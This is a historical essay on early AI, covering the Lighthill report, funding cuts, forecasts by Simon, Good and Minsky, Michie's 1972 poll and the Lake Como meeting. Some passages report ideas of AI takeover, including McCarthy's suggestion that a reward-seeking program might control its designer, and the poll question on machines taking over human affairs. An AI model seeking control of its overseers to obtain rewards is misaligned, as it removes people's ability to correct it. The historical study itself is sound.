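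Lighthill's main technical argument was that general-purpose programs face a combinatorial explosion in the number of ways they can combine their stored facts. In his view, a program could avoid this only if people gave it detailed knowledge of one subject, so that it could ignore irrelevant combinations. He concluded that the intelligence in the successful programs came from the people who wrote them, and that these programs would not develop into general ones.

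Lighthill used chess as his test case. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced county club players, and they depended on formulas that people had written for scoring positions. He praised Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU at length but drew a similar lesson from it. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about blocks on a table, and he expected a wider subject to bring back the combinatorial explosion.

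This described the programs of 1972 well but was less accurate in places as a forecast. Lighthill called the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach", yet banks were using it to read cheques before the end of the century. He had better reason to doubt that anyone in the 20th century would build a general system that learned from a large store of knowledge. Researchers did so later, with programs that learned most of what they needed from data rather than from programmers.

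### The replies and the television debate

In his reply to Lighthill, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected that B should stand for "basic" research. He wrote that its aim was to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not a factory or a brain used them. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and category B was meant to find rules of thumb to get around it. Nobody could yet know whether such rules would work with very large stores of knowledge. He also rejected Lighthill's suggestion that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, arguing that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

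Sutherland did not defend Edinburgh, however. He thought much British work was about seven years behind that of the main American laboratories and that spending £1 million at once would be wasteful. He wanted young researchers to train in the United States and to have a PDP-10 when they returned.

The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham mostly agreed with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label". He doubted that many general principles remained to be found, but he named one that three researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had already proved. They showed that a search guided by estimates of the remaining distance will find the shortest route if the estimates are never too high. This result is a useful counterexample to Lighthill because it holds for any subject, although someone still has to supply the estimates.

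Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans, and had listed them only because he had read their papers. He compared robots to wind tunnels. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, he argued, and wind tunnels are test equipment for it. Robots were likewise test equipment for a theory of intelligence. This was a clever argument to use against an expert on fluids, but Michie admitted that the theory was still primitive. Agar points out that Michie himself, in an earlier report to the council, had drawn computing and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, joined by a bridge with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his map from that drawing.

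McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* made an objection similar to Sutherland's. He wrote that if one takes the three categories seriously, most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". The categories left out what McCarthy considered the field's main work, the study of problem-solving independent of its uses and of how brains do it.

In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London on the proposition that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. Lighthill, an outsider to the field, argued for the proposition against three experts, Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. The funding decision that mattered most to Michie had already gone against him.

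### The council's motives and the effect on Edinburgh

In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) disputes that the Science Research Council commissioned the survey. He says Flowers, the council's chairman, commissioned it personally after reading a draft review by the council's computing committee, which wanted more support for machine intelligence. Lighthill's introduction also attributes the decision to Flowers. Michie contrasts this with ALPAC, whose committee of specialists gave other researchers confidence that the advice was not superficial, whether or not they agreed with its conclusion.

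Communications of the ACM goes much further and states that the purpose of the commission was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar's article in the British Journal for the History of Science, which draws on both men's papers, shows only that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which made the report less independent than it appeared. Agar attributes the criticism of category B to Lighthill's belief, held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed an important paper on aircraft noise for 16 months to rewrite it for engine designers.

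The two explanations are compatible. A chairman who wanted a sceptical report could have chosen someone who was already sceptical, and Lighthill could have written what he believed. Publishing Michie's reply alongside the survey does not prove that the council was impartial, since it could already have made up its mind. Agar's account of the steer does not by itself establish that there was an instruction to close a particular laboratory.

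Lighthill's later remarks show that he welcomed the result. In 1982 he wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He told an interviewer in 1986 that he had wanted to dampen enthusiasm for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. He made both comments a decade or more after the event, when he had a reputation to defend.

Michie also had reasons to remember events in a particular way, and his complaints about Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh changed. In 1973 he asked why Lighthill had not requested to see the robotics work there. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but did not want anyone to operate it or the project leaders to explain it. Both accounts suggest a brief inspection.

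The Freddy project lost its support in February 1973, two months before the report came out. Michie writes of a "wholesale shut-down" in which the most gifted researchers left for jobs abroad. But AI at Edinburgh survived. Williams records that the university formed a Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974 under Bernard Meltzer and put Michie in a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex that year, but Gregory had gone to Bristol in 1970, before anyone asked Lighthill for a report, and the founders had quarrelled from the beginning. Besides taking away Michie's money, the review probably gave the university an opportunity to separate people who already worked badly together.

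Its effect on British AI as a whole lasted longer. The archive hosting the Lighthill volume describes a massive loss of confidence that persisted for almost a decade. When the government returned to the subject in the 1980s through its Alvey programme, officials called the work "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Michie thought they were avoiding the words "artificial intelligence".

### Whether the reviewers considered a takeover

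ALPAC asked whether machines could translate Russian well and cheaply enough. Its account of machine translation and its main conclusions do not discuss machines that might control people. Fear of losing jobs appears as a joke, in a quotation from a translator who saw no need yet to throw a monkey wrench into the machinery. The committee worried more about readers, and thought that giving them unedited machine output would be "regressive and unkind" unless it saved a lot of money.

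Lighthill came closer to the subject of takeover, because respected scientists had written to him about "awe-inspiring possibilities" if machine intelligence exceeded human intelligence by the year 2000. Fear of takeover starts from the same prediction, but Lighthill did not ask what such machines might do. He treated the letters as inflated predictions and as a reason to compare earlier promises with results. He mentioned Frankenstein only to suggest why people enjoyed building robots.

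Lighthill also argued that a mind with no emotions or relationships would be of little use, because it could not tell which problems were worth solving. Neisser had made a similar point in Fortune in 1964 to argue against letting computers make social or military decisions. Lighthill took it as another reason to think that AI was nowhere near its goal. Longuet-Higgins gave the clearest warning in the volume. He feared that automation would "inflict multiple injuries on human society" if it developed without regard to the study of human thought. These injuries could include lost jobs or bad decisions by machines, but he did not say that machines would take control.

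Neither review is therefore evidence that officials feared intelligent machines, or that they had considered the danger and dismissed it. A council that doubted whether a robot could recognise a cup had little reason to consider whether robots might take over. The prospect of losing funding may also have made researchers more careful. Powell (2023) argues in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that threats to funding helped persuade those who met at Lake Como in June 1972 to put off acting on the risks they discussed.

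### The Mansfield Amendment and ARPA

In the United States, pressure on AI groups came from Congress, where members worried during the Vietnam War that the armed forces had too much influence over university research. Senator Mike Mansfield won a restriction barring the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

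Congress passed this law in November 1969 as section 203 of Public Law 91-121, which authorised military procurement for the 1970 budget year. It covered all research under that act, not just ARPA's. In October 1970 Congress replaced it with a weaker rule that required only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, so the strict wording was in force for about a year. Communications of the ACM incorrectly dates the 1969 law to 1973 and describes it as a prohibition on ARPA. ARPA became DARPA, with a D for Defense, in March 1972.

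The correct date shows that Lighthill's report did not prompt the law, since Flowers had not yet approached him. Communications of the ACM also casts doubt on the claim that a British attack on one laboratory caused a wider collapse in funding. The law alone cannot have ended ARPA's support for AI either, because Licklider had justified the research as a contribution to military command several years earlier. But DARPA began to ask for more direct military benefits and attached more conditions to its money, while the National Science Foundation took on more responsibility for basic research. The groups at MIT and Stanford had the most to lose from these changes because they had developed with large grants that set few specific objectives.

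## What AI researchers forecast, and their 1972 meeting and poll

When scientists wrote to Lighthill about machines that might surpass people by 2000, he took this as a reason to check what AI researchers had promised earlier. Several had given dates, so their forecasts are fairly easy to check now. The forecasts people still quote come mostly from Simon, Good and Minsky. Sixty-seven computer scientists answered a poll on the same subject in 1972, and most were much more cautious. That June, ten people met on Lake Como in Italy to discuss what intelligent machines might do to society.

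### Simon's four predictions for 1967

The most precise forecasts come from a 1957 lecture on operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like factory production. Simon wrote the lecture with Newell and delivered it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages. Simon and Newell argued that operations research had helped production clerks more than vice-presidents, because most important business decisions are "ill-structured". The goal is vague, or the things that matter, such as the wording of a sick-leave policy, can't be expressed in numbers, or nobody knows a procedure for finding the answer. People handle such problems with judgement and intuition, and Simon and Newell said that heuristic programs had begun to do the same.

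They warned that successful examples were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, they mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from O, another that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. Based on these examples, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Simon's prediction | By 1967 | When it came true |
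|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | No | 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | 1996 at the earliest |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Not clearly | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or qualitative statements about them | No | It hasn't |

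In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov kept his title, but Simon had made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing, so his prediction came true after 40 years instead of ten.

The date for the mathematics forecast depends on how important the theorem has to be. The earliest good candidate is 1996, 39 years after the lecture, when a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. But people had posed the problem, so the program proved the theorem without discovering it. A stricter standard of importance could move the date to 2026, when AI solved major open problems.

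The music prediction is harder to score because nobody named the critics who would judge the music. Simon said in the lecture that "a competent judge" had found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting, which is weaker than finding that it had considerable value. The psychology prediction failed, even in the full version that Burck gives, which was easier to satisfy because it included qualitative statements about the properties of programs. Computer models became an important kind of theory about memory and problem-solving, but most theories in psychology never took that form.

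In 1964, three years before the deadline, Simon told Burck that he still thought his forecast was justified.

### Dates for a human-level machine

Researchers were vaguer about when a human-level machine, one with roughly the general intelligence of an adult, would arrive. Muehlhauser traced many of their published forecasts to the original sources. This table lists the main ones, plus one that Minsky gave Burck for Fortune.

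| Forecaster | Forecast | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Machines will handle the whole range of problems that people do, "in a visible future" | None |
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" within 20 years | 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | Minsky died in 2016 |
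| Good, 1962 | A machine as able as a human baby, which people educate and ask to design a better one | 1978 |
| Minsky, 1964 | Computers will be smarter than people in many ways in 30 years | 1994 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not in the 20th century | 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1992 to 1997 |
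| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 |

All the dates in the right-hand column passed without a human-level machine, but some of the forecasts are still hard to call wrong. Minsky hedged his 1961 forecast with "may", and a 1994 computer was smarter than people in some ways, such as arithmetic. He also told Burck that a computer might hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, in five if researchers worked hard, or never if they loafed, which no result could have contradicted.

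Good was more careful about his uncertainty than the others and changed his dates openly. In 1959 his forecast applied only if people built an artificial brain within 100 years, which he thought "odds on". In 1962 he gave the year 1978 "for what it is worth" and put the cost at $10 to the power of 8.7 plus or minus 1, which is about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970 he had moved the central date to 1994, 16 years later than the date he gave in 1962.

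Good also described what would happen without an intelligence explosion, an outcome he thought less likely. Machines might be only "fantastically useful" for finding information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the music and poetry would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards". This describes the chatbots of the early 2020s better than anything Simon or Minsky wrote.

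Forecasts like these could feed fear of a takeover. Burck quotes Minsky's belief that an era was beginning that "will quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". Minsky may have meant only that such machines would be the most important technology of the time, as people say that railways dominated the Victorian age, but a nervous reader of Fortune could have taken him literally.

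### Simon's forecast in context

Simon's 1960 sentence about "any work that a man can do" is probably the most quoted forecast of the period. Many writers date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser thinks these writers exaggerate the forecast, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep some work. He listed jobs that involve dealing with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some problem-solving and services that customers want face to face. He also thought people would spend less time on an organisation's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it.

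Simon reached this conclusion through comparative advantage, the economists' principle that people should do the work in which they are least far behind. Suppose a machine can process 100 forms or dig two yards of ditch in an hour, while a person can process five forms or dig one yard. The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to dig one yard, the machine could process 50 forms and the person only five, so it makes sense for the person to dig.

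The passage helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests. It shows that Simon did not expect machines to leave people without jobs, which is lost when the sentence is quoted alone. But comparative advantage would give people work even if machines surpassed them at everything, so the passage is not evidence that he had a weaker machine in mind. His technical claim, that machines would be capable of all human work by 1980, was wrong.

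Muehlhauser's broader point about the forecasts is more convincing. Only five of the 65 published predictions he worked with came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. The vast majority of early AI papers contain no forecast of when a human-level machine might arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, and journalists had less reason to quote them.

Some published forecasts were cautious. In 1960 Licklider, who later ran ARPA's computing office, cited a study group on the Air Force's research needs, which thought machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime, perhaps for 15 years, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In 1963 Shannon compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished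 drilling". He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but no spectacular results from simulating nerve cells unless biologists had a breakthrough.

One reason for optimism came from chess. According to a 1983 book by Feigenbaum and McCorduck, quoted by Muehlhauser, the first AI researchers believed that great chess players used the same principles as all other intelligent thought. If so, a program that mastered chess would have been most of the way to general intelligence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reply that many brilliant people play chess badly and many brilliant players are otherwise ordinary. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could do nothing else, so mastering chess did not require general intelligence.

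### The 1972 poll

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. He wrote in *Nature* that there was no objective basis for predicting progress, so he could offer only a sample of opinion.

In his article, Michie listed seven abilities that an intelligent system needed, including making plans, recovering from mistakes, accepting new goals and learning from its own record. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon had only one of them, because programmers had prepared it for every likely situation. A trip to the tobacconist and back would have been much harder, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet, and nobody could write instructions for every combination. Each of the seven abilities already existed in some experimental program, and Michie thought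 a primitive system with all of them was "not very far off". He admitted that researchers understood least about the most interesting one, drawing general conclusions from particular cases.

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) includes a table of the answers about human-level machines. Muehlhauser's percentages come from that table and add up to 101 because of rounding.

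| Wait for a human-level machine, from 1972 | Share of answers | When the answer expired |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | It has no deadline |

By 1992 about a quarter of the respondents had proved too optimistic, and by 2022, 59 percent had. The remaining 42 percent made a prediction that the passage of time cannot refute, so they deserve less credit than people who named a year and got it right. Even so, they avoided a mistake that Simon, Good and Minsky had made in public.

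Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that the median answer in the 1972 poll was 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually 30 to 40. The table in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* supports this, with median dates of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI in four groups surveyed by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for a 2014 study. Grace notes that the 1972 poll seems to have offered only five answers, so some people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Still, these answers don't fit the old joke that AI researchers always predict success in 20 years. The poll cannot show that AI researchers were equally cautious in 1960, before most of the disappointments.

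Michie also reported answers to a question about the risk of an "ultimate 'takeover' of human affairs by intelligent machines". About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". On another question, most respondents expected machine intelligence to enhance rather than weaken human intellectual and cultural life. The two results are compatible, since someone can expect machine intelligence to do a great deal of good and still think it might end in disaster.

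The poll is the best evidence there is of how seriously people in the field took the possibility of a takeover. Roughly half of those who answered thought the risk was more than negligible, a surprisingly high share when the best robots could barely push blocks around a room. The word "ultimate" in the question may explain this, since no date was given and a respondent who expected human-level machines in 200 years could still call the risk substantial. The article doesn't link the answers to the two questions, so readers can't tell whether respondents who expected intelligent machines soon were more worried.

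The main weakness of the poll is its sample. Michie did not explain how he chose the 67 people or how many others ignored the questionnaire. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Powell found in the archives that Michie used the same questionnaire at the Lake Como meeting and then sent it to the larger group, which largely settles the question. With a random sample of 67, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The error here could be larger, because Michie may have asked mainly people he knew.

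The number of people who answered each question is also uncertain. Grace reports 63 answers to the question about human-level machines, which suggests that four people skipped it. Michie gives no number for the takeover question. If only 40 people answered it, "about half" would mean about 20. AI Impacts also writes that almost all participants expected to wait more than 20 years, which cannot be right if 27 percent chose 20 years or less.

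### Forecasts of products

Firschein and colleagues, who worked at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, also ran their own study. They thought machines were "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought, and asked experts about particular products instead. Their article in IEEE Spectrum (1974) describes a Delphi study of 41 AI specialists. In this method, organisers collect anonymous answers, send everyone a summary of the group's opinion and let them revise their answers. At a separate workshop in San Francisco, engineers acted as consultants to an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, and judged most of the 21 products on a list feasible within 15 years.

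The experts expected prototypes of factory robots that could see what they were handling by about 1980, along with automatic medical diagnosis and a machine that could learn any new game from a human teacher. They expected robot tutors in the early 1980s and typewriters that took dictation at normal speed in the mid-1980s. The experts were roughly right about factory robots, since Freddy could already assemble a toy car. They were too early about the game player and the typewriter. Consumers could not buy software that transcribed continuous speech until the late 1990s.

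Firschein and colleagues reported problems with the method. Answering all three rounds took about five hours, and some experts who disliked the questions replied half-heartedly. Participants also rated their own expertise. Experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, so nearly everyone came out as "moderately expert" and the best-informed answers got no extra weight.

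Their worries about these products were mostly practical. Some mobile robots were already fast and strong enough to hurt someone, and they asked whether designers should be free to release such machines onto city streets without a review. They proposed a board like those for medical ethics and safety, with lawyers and political advisers as well as AI researchers. They also mentioned lost jobs, complete dependence on machines for tasks like economic forecasting, and the "concentration of decision-making in fewer hands". They did not discuss the danger of a full takeover.

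### The meeting at Lake Como

Michie had started planning a conference on these questions in August 1970. In April 1971 he told the Rockefeller Foundation that he wanted to discuss "possible threats to man", such as lost jobs, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intelligence. His title for the conference was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". Robert Morison, who had handled the Dartmouth proposal in 1955 and doubted it, was among those who wrote to the foundation about the request. The foundation agreed to host the meeting at its villa at Bellagio from 11 to 15 June 1972.

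To explain the theme, Michie sent the foundation a paper by Gregory, his former colleague at Edinburgh. Gregory argued that a technology's most important effects often come from causes nobody has noticed. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also argued that nobody could settle the case of a machine acting as a judge by adding up good and bad results, because the question was a moral one.

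Gregory did not go to Italy. Powell's study, which draws on the foundation's files and Michie's papers, lists ten participants:

- Michie, from Edinburgh
- John McCarthy and Cordell Green, from Stanford
- Peter Landin, from Queen Mary College, London
- John Alan Robinson, from Syracuse University
- Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow, from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto
- Peter Will, from IBM
- Takayasu Ito, from Mitsubishi Electric
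- Lord Balfour of Burleigh, from the Bank of Scotland

Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but McCarthy had been at Stanford for about ten years. Taylor had been one of the ARPA directors who funded much of American AI. Balfour attended as a layman with a personal interest in the subject. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended. Michie insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference, but Olson listed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee".

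Green's unpublished outline of the discussion lists these dangers:

- people lose freedom because they transfer decisions to machines
- people lose control because they cannot understand complex systems
- automatic networks that run cities disregard human values
- "political megalomaniacs" use machine intelligence
- democratic governments become tyrannical through better ways to detect, persuade and coerce people
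- countries compete ruthlessly over machine intelligence

The first item is delegation fear almost word for word, and most of the others concern what people might do with machines. The items about losing control and city networks come closest to takeover. Michie explained in Nature how this might happen. Cities would gradually connect the computers that ran their telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, then add programs that planned and made decisions for themselves. Residents would come to depend on a system that nobody fully understood or controlled. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the system could do great harm without having the goal of ruling anyone.

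The group suggested remedies, including audits of computer programs, state monitoring of access to large databases, and programs that could help people understand other programs. They also listed benefits. Factories could make varied goods again instead of identical ones, and amateurs might use computers to help build a house or publish their writing. They could not agree on whether it would be good or bad if people merged with intelligent machines into "mixed societies".

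All of them signed a conclusion that developments in computing would have "increasingly important social consequences". They did not recommend any action or commit themselves to further work, and wrote that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate". Balfour also doubted that the time was right.

### Whether "too early" was sincere

Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous". The participants speculated freely for five days and predicted several dangers quite accurately, so they can hardly have believed that speculation was impossible. Powell gives two main reasons for their reluctance to act. The first is that Michie was worried about money because of Lighthill's review. In 1971 he had planned to discuss only threats, but Green's 1972 outline gave about as much space to benefits, and the title had changed from "responsibility"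 to the milder "social implications". The second is that McCarthy was so optimistic about AI that he expected it to solve the problems it created. In the speech he planned for the meeting, he wrote that with AI people would understand the consequences of different policies "much better than we understand them now".

The evidence that Michie was worried is good, but the inference from his worries to the group's conclusion is weaker. Lighthill did not finish his survey until July 1972, a month after the meeting, so Michie may have feared the result but could not have known it. In February he had written that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it", which sounds as if Michie still hoped to win him over. Most of the others had little to lose from a British review. McCarthy and Green worked in California, and five participants worked for Xerox, IBM, Mitsubishi or a bank. American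 researchers had their own funding worries after the Mansfield Amendment, but Powell doesn't show that these affected what the group signed. Powell also writes that more research is needed to establish how funding and optimism combined for each participant.

A simpler explanation is that they meant it. McCarthy believed that people could probably build a machine more intelligent than themselves, but only after fundamental discoveries that might take five years or 500. Before then, he thought, any policy would rest on guesses about how the machine worked. He had considered how a takeover might happen. A program that worked for rewards from its designer might get them more easily by controlling the designer than by pleasing him. He thought such programs could be dangerous if people built them without precautions, but that the existing ones were far too primitive to do any harm. McCarthy was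 still giving reporters the range of five to 500 years in 1977, when he had no conference to get through, so it looks like his real opinion.

Michie's later behaviour also suggests that he cared about the subject and had not called it premature only to protect his budget. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others had shown little interest. In 1974, 1975 and 1976 he tried and failed to hold another conference on the Greek island of Spetsai, to which he invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams.

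The participants' view that it was "too early" was sincere, and it was reasonable for human-level machines in 1972. But it was a much weaker reason to put off thinking about databases, surveillance and automatic decisions, which needed no scientific breakthrough and which several people in the group worked on or understood well. The participants seem to have treated all of these as one distant problem and postponed them together. Their optimism about AI may have encouraged this, because people who expected an intelligent machine to eventually give better policy advice than any committee would see little for a committee to do in the meantime.

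### Weizenbaum's book and the replies

Before the meeting, Michie had circulated an article in which Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on computers and society relied on computer scientists to protect everyone else from harm. Weizenbaum developed his objections in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of the book, says the book aims to show that computers should not do certain things and that scientists should not do certain kinds of research.

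Taube and Dreyfus based their cases on what computers could not do, but Weizenbaum saw in his book "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle reach. He argued that a computer would learn about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. His argument did not depend on anyone's forecast, because a cleverer machine would be no better suited to a decision that requires understanding human life from the inside. He also had no reason to wait for human-level machines before objecting, since psychiatrists had proposed automatic therapy in 1966 on the strength of programs like ELIZA.

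Weizenbaum also attacked what he called "the imperialism of instrumental reason", the belief that every question is about finding the best means to an end. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, summarises one of his examples. Some American scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, scattering landmines widely.

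McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. He read it as a claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, and linked its politics to the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s. He objected most strongly to its position on therapy, because he could not see what was wrong with using a program if it cured patients. He also challenged Weizenbaum to name a way to gain knowledge other than science.

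In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied that he had set any limit on computers' reasoning. On therapy, he replied that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient lost. He feared that patients who talked to a machine would learn to see themselves as objects. His reply only partly answers McCarthy, because he offered no evidence that patients would react this way, and most people who had used ELIZA seem to have enjoyed it. But McCarthy had assumed that a cure is easy to recognise. If Weizenbaum was right about the effect on patients, a program could remove their symptoms and still leave them worse off.

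Weizenbaum and McCarthy also disagreed about speech recognition, which the Defense Department was funding. Weizenbaum wrote that its main sponsor saw it as a step towards an automated battlefield, and that he himself thought governments would use it to listen in on people. McCarthy accused him of claiming that surveillance was the department's purpose. In reply, Weizenbaum cited a New York Times report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort intercepted cables and telex messages. He assumed the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet understand speech. The Como group's 1972 list of dangers had included this kind of surveillance, as new techniques of "social detection".

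Some AI researchers thought both men had a point. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, written at MIT and sent to McCarthy, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) found important concerns behind the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". He also called McCarthy's review very well done.

Michie also rejected the book. He believed that science and technology were on balance forces for good, and wrote that scientists who shared this belief would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy". But both men worried about programs that nobody could understand and about how intelligent machines would affect people's view of themselves, and Michie was still trying to organise his conference on Spetsai.

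## How historians judge the gap between promise and performance

The first full history of AI appeared in 1979, when most of the people in it were still working. Historians since then have agreed that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s promised far more than their programs could do. They disagree about why researchers promised so much and whether funders punished the field for falling short. Much of the disagreement comes from the evidence they use, because a historian who interviews a laboratory's founders learns different things from one who counts a society's members.

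### The founders' story

Pamela McCorduck interviewed many of the founders for *Machines Who Think* (1979), and Daniel Crevier also drew on interviews for his 1993 history. Both books describe a small group of bold pioneers who succeed early, run into much harder problems and eventually recover. In passages that Muehlhauser quotes, Crevier writes that the early experiments "were fun to watch" but used techniques that worked only on carefully simplified problems. He thought the field was "older and wiser" by the end of the 1970s, though the intelligent machine seemed no closer than ten years before.

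Interviews preserve details that nobody put in research papers, such as Raphael's complaint that Life's reporter had never seen Shakey go down the hall. They also let the founders explain their own failures. McCorduck was close to several of them, since her husband, Joseph Traub, headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon for most of the 1970s. In 1983 she and Feigenbaum published a book that urged the United States to start a large national AI project. She therefore had some interest in a story that ends with the field's recovery, though that doesn't make her history wrong.

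McCorduck presented AI as the latest attempt to satisfy a very old wish for artificial minds. Shaw, who programmed the Logic Theorist, took a more modest view, telling her in June 1975 that he had seen AI as a way to get past the limits of operations research, not as the threat that science fiction writers kept describing. Few early researchers addressed the connection between such fiction and their work so directly, and his answer does not support the idea that stories of dangerous machines drew people into the field.

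Garvey tells a similar story of boom and bust but focuses on the promises. He quotes Hans Moravec, a roboticist who told Crevier that many researchers had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". They had promised ARPA too much and delivered less, but felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. This helps explain how forecasts could stay bold despite disappointing results.

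Two of Garvey's other claims are weaker. He writes that Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions led ARPA to start funding AI, but ARPA's computing office opened only in 1962, and Licklider chose people he already trusted. Garvey also suggests that fear of "cybernation" faded in the late 1960s because the AI pioneers had not kept their promises. Unemployment had fallen to 3.5 percent by 1969, which is a simpler reason for people to stop worrying about their jobs.

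His evidence that fear brought in money is better for the 1980s. In their 1983 book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned that a Japanese computing project threatened American economic power, and a billion-dollar DARPA programme soon followed. Feigenbaum later said the book "definitely helped sell that project". But the Japanese machines worried Congress and the Pentagon only because a foreign competitor would own them.

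### A few laboratories and their sponsors

Fleck's sociological study *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982) described an "establishment" of a few linked laboratories. Their leaders shared sponsors, students and access to large computers, so they could largely decide what counted as AI.

Later figures support him. Thomas Haigh, a historian at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who wrote five columns on AI for Communications of the ACM, cites McCorduck's count of the nine invited papers at the main international AI conference in 1977. Six came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those two. In slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, Haigh adds that the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977 had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford.

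Fleck's account explains why the forecasts of three or four people were taken to represent the whole field, which the founders' story takes for granted. Simon and Minsky ran leading laboratories and trained many of the people who ran the others. Fleck's approach is less helpful in explaining why the programs fell short, because even well-connected researchers faced the combinatorial explosion.

Other historians have focused on what the sponsors wanted. In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards argues that under ARPA's influence AI became part of an attempt to enclose the United States in an "impenetrable bubble of high technology". Jonnie Penn's dissertation criticizes the term "good old-fashioned AI", a common name for the programs of this period, for hiding their military origins and making them sound apolitical. Yarden Katz goes further and argues that AI has continuously served militarism,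 imperialism and capitalism.

Haigh points out that the armed forces paid for most early computing and that AI cost little compared with air defence or missile guidance. He is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small part of the Cold War budget to their own obsessions. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master". Minsky claimed that Defense Department money was less corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

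Both sides could be right, because a sponsor and a researcher can want different things from the same grant. Licklider told ARPA that AI would help commanders, while the people he paid wrote chess programs because they found chess interesting. Edwards's evidence about the sponsors doesn't show that the researchers shared their aims, and the sponsor Agre remembers as indulgent may still have wanted something in return.

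Military purposes also don't explain how wide the gap became. Haigh notes that researchers in computer graphics, databases and scientific computing made over-optimistic predictions in the same years, which they or their successors eventually met and surpassed. ARPA supported graphics too. If similar money and optimism led to success in one subject and decades of delay in another, most of the difference must lie in the problems themselves. Nobody knew at the time how much harder it would be to make a machine understand a story than to make it draw a picture.

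### A myth that lived on argument

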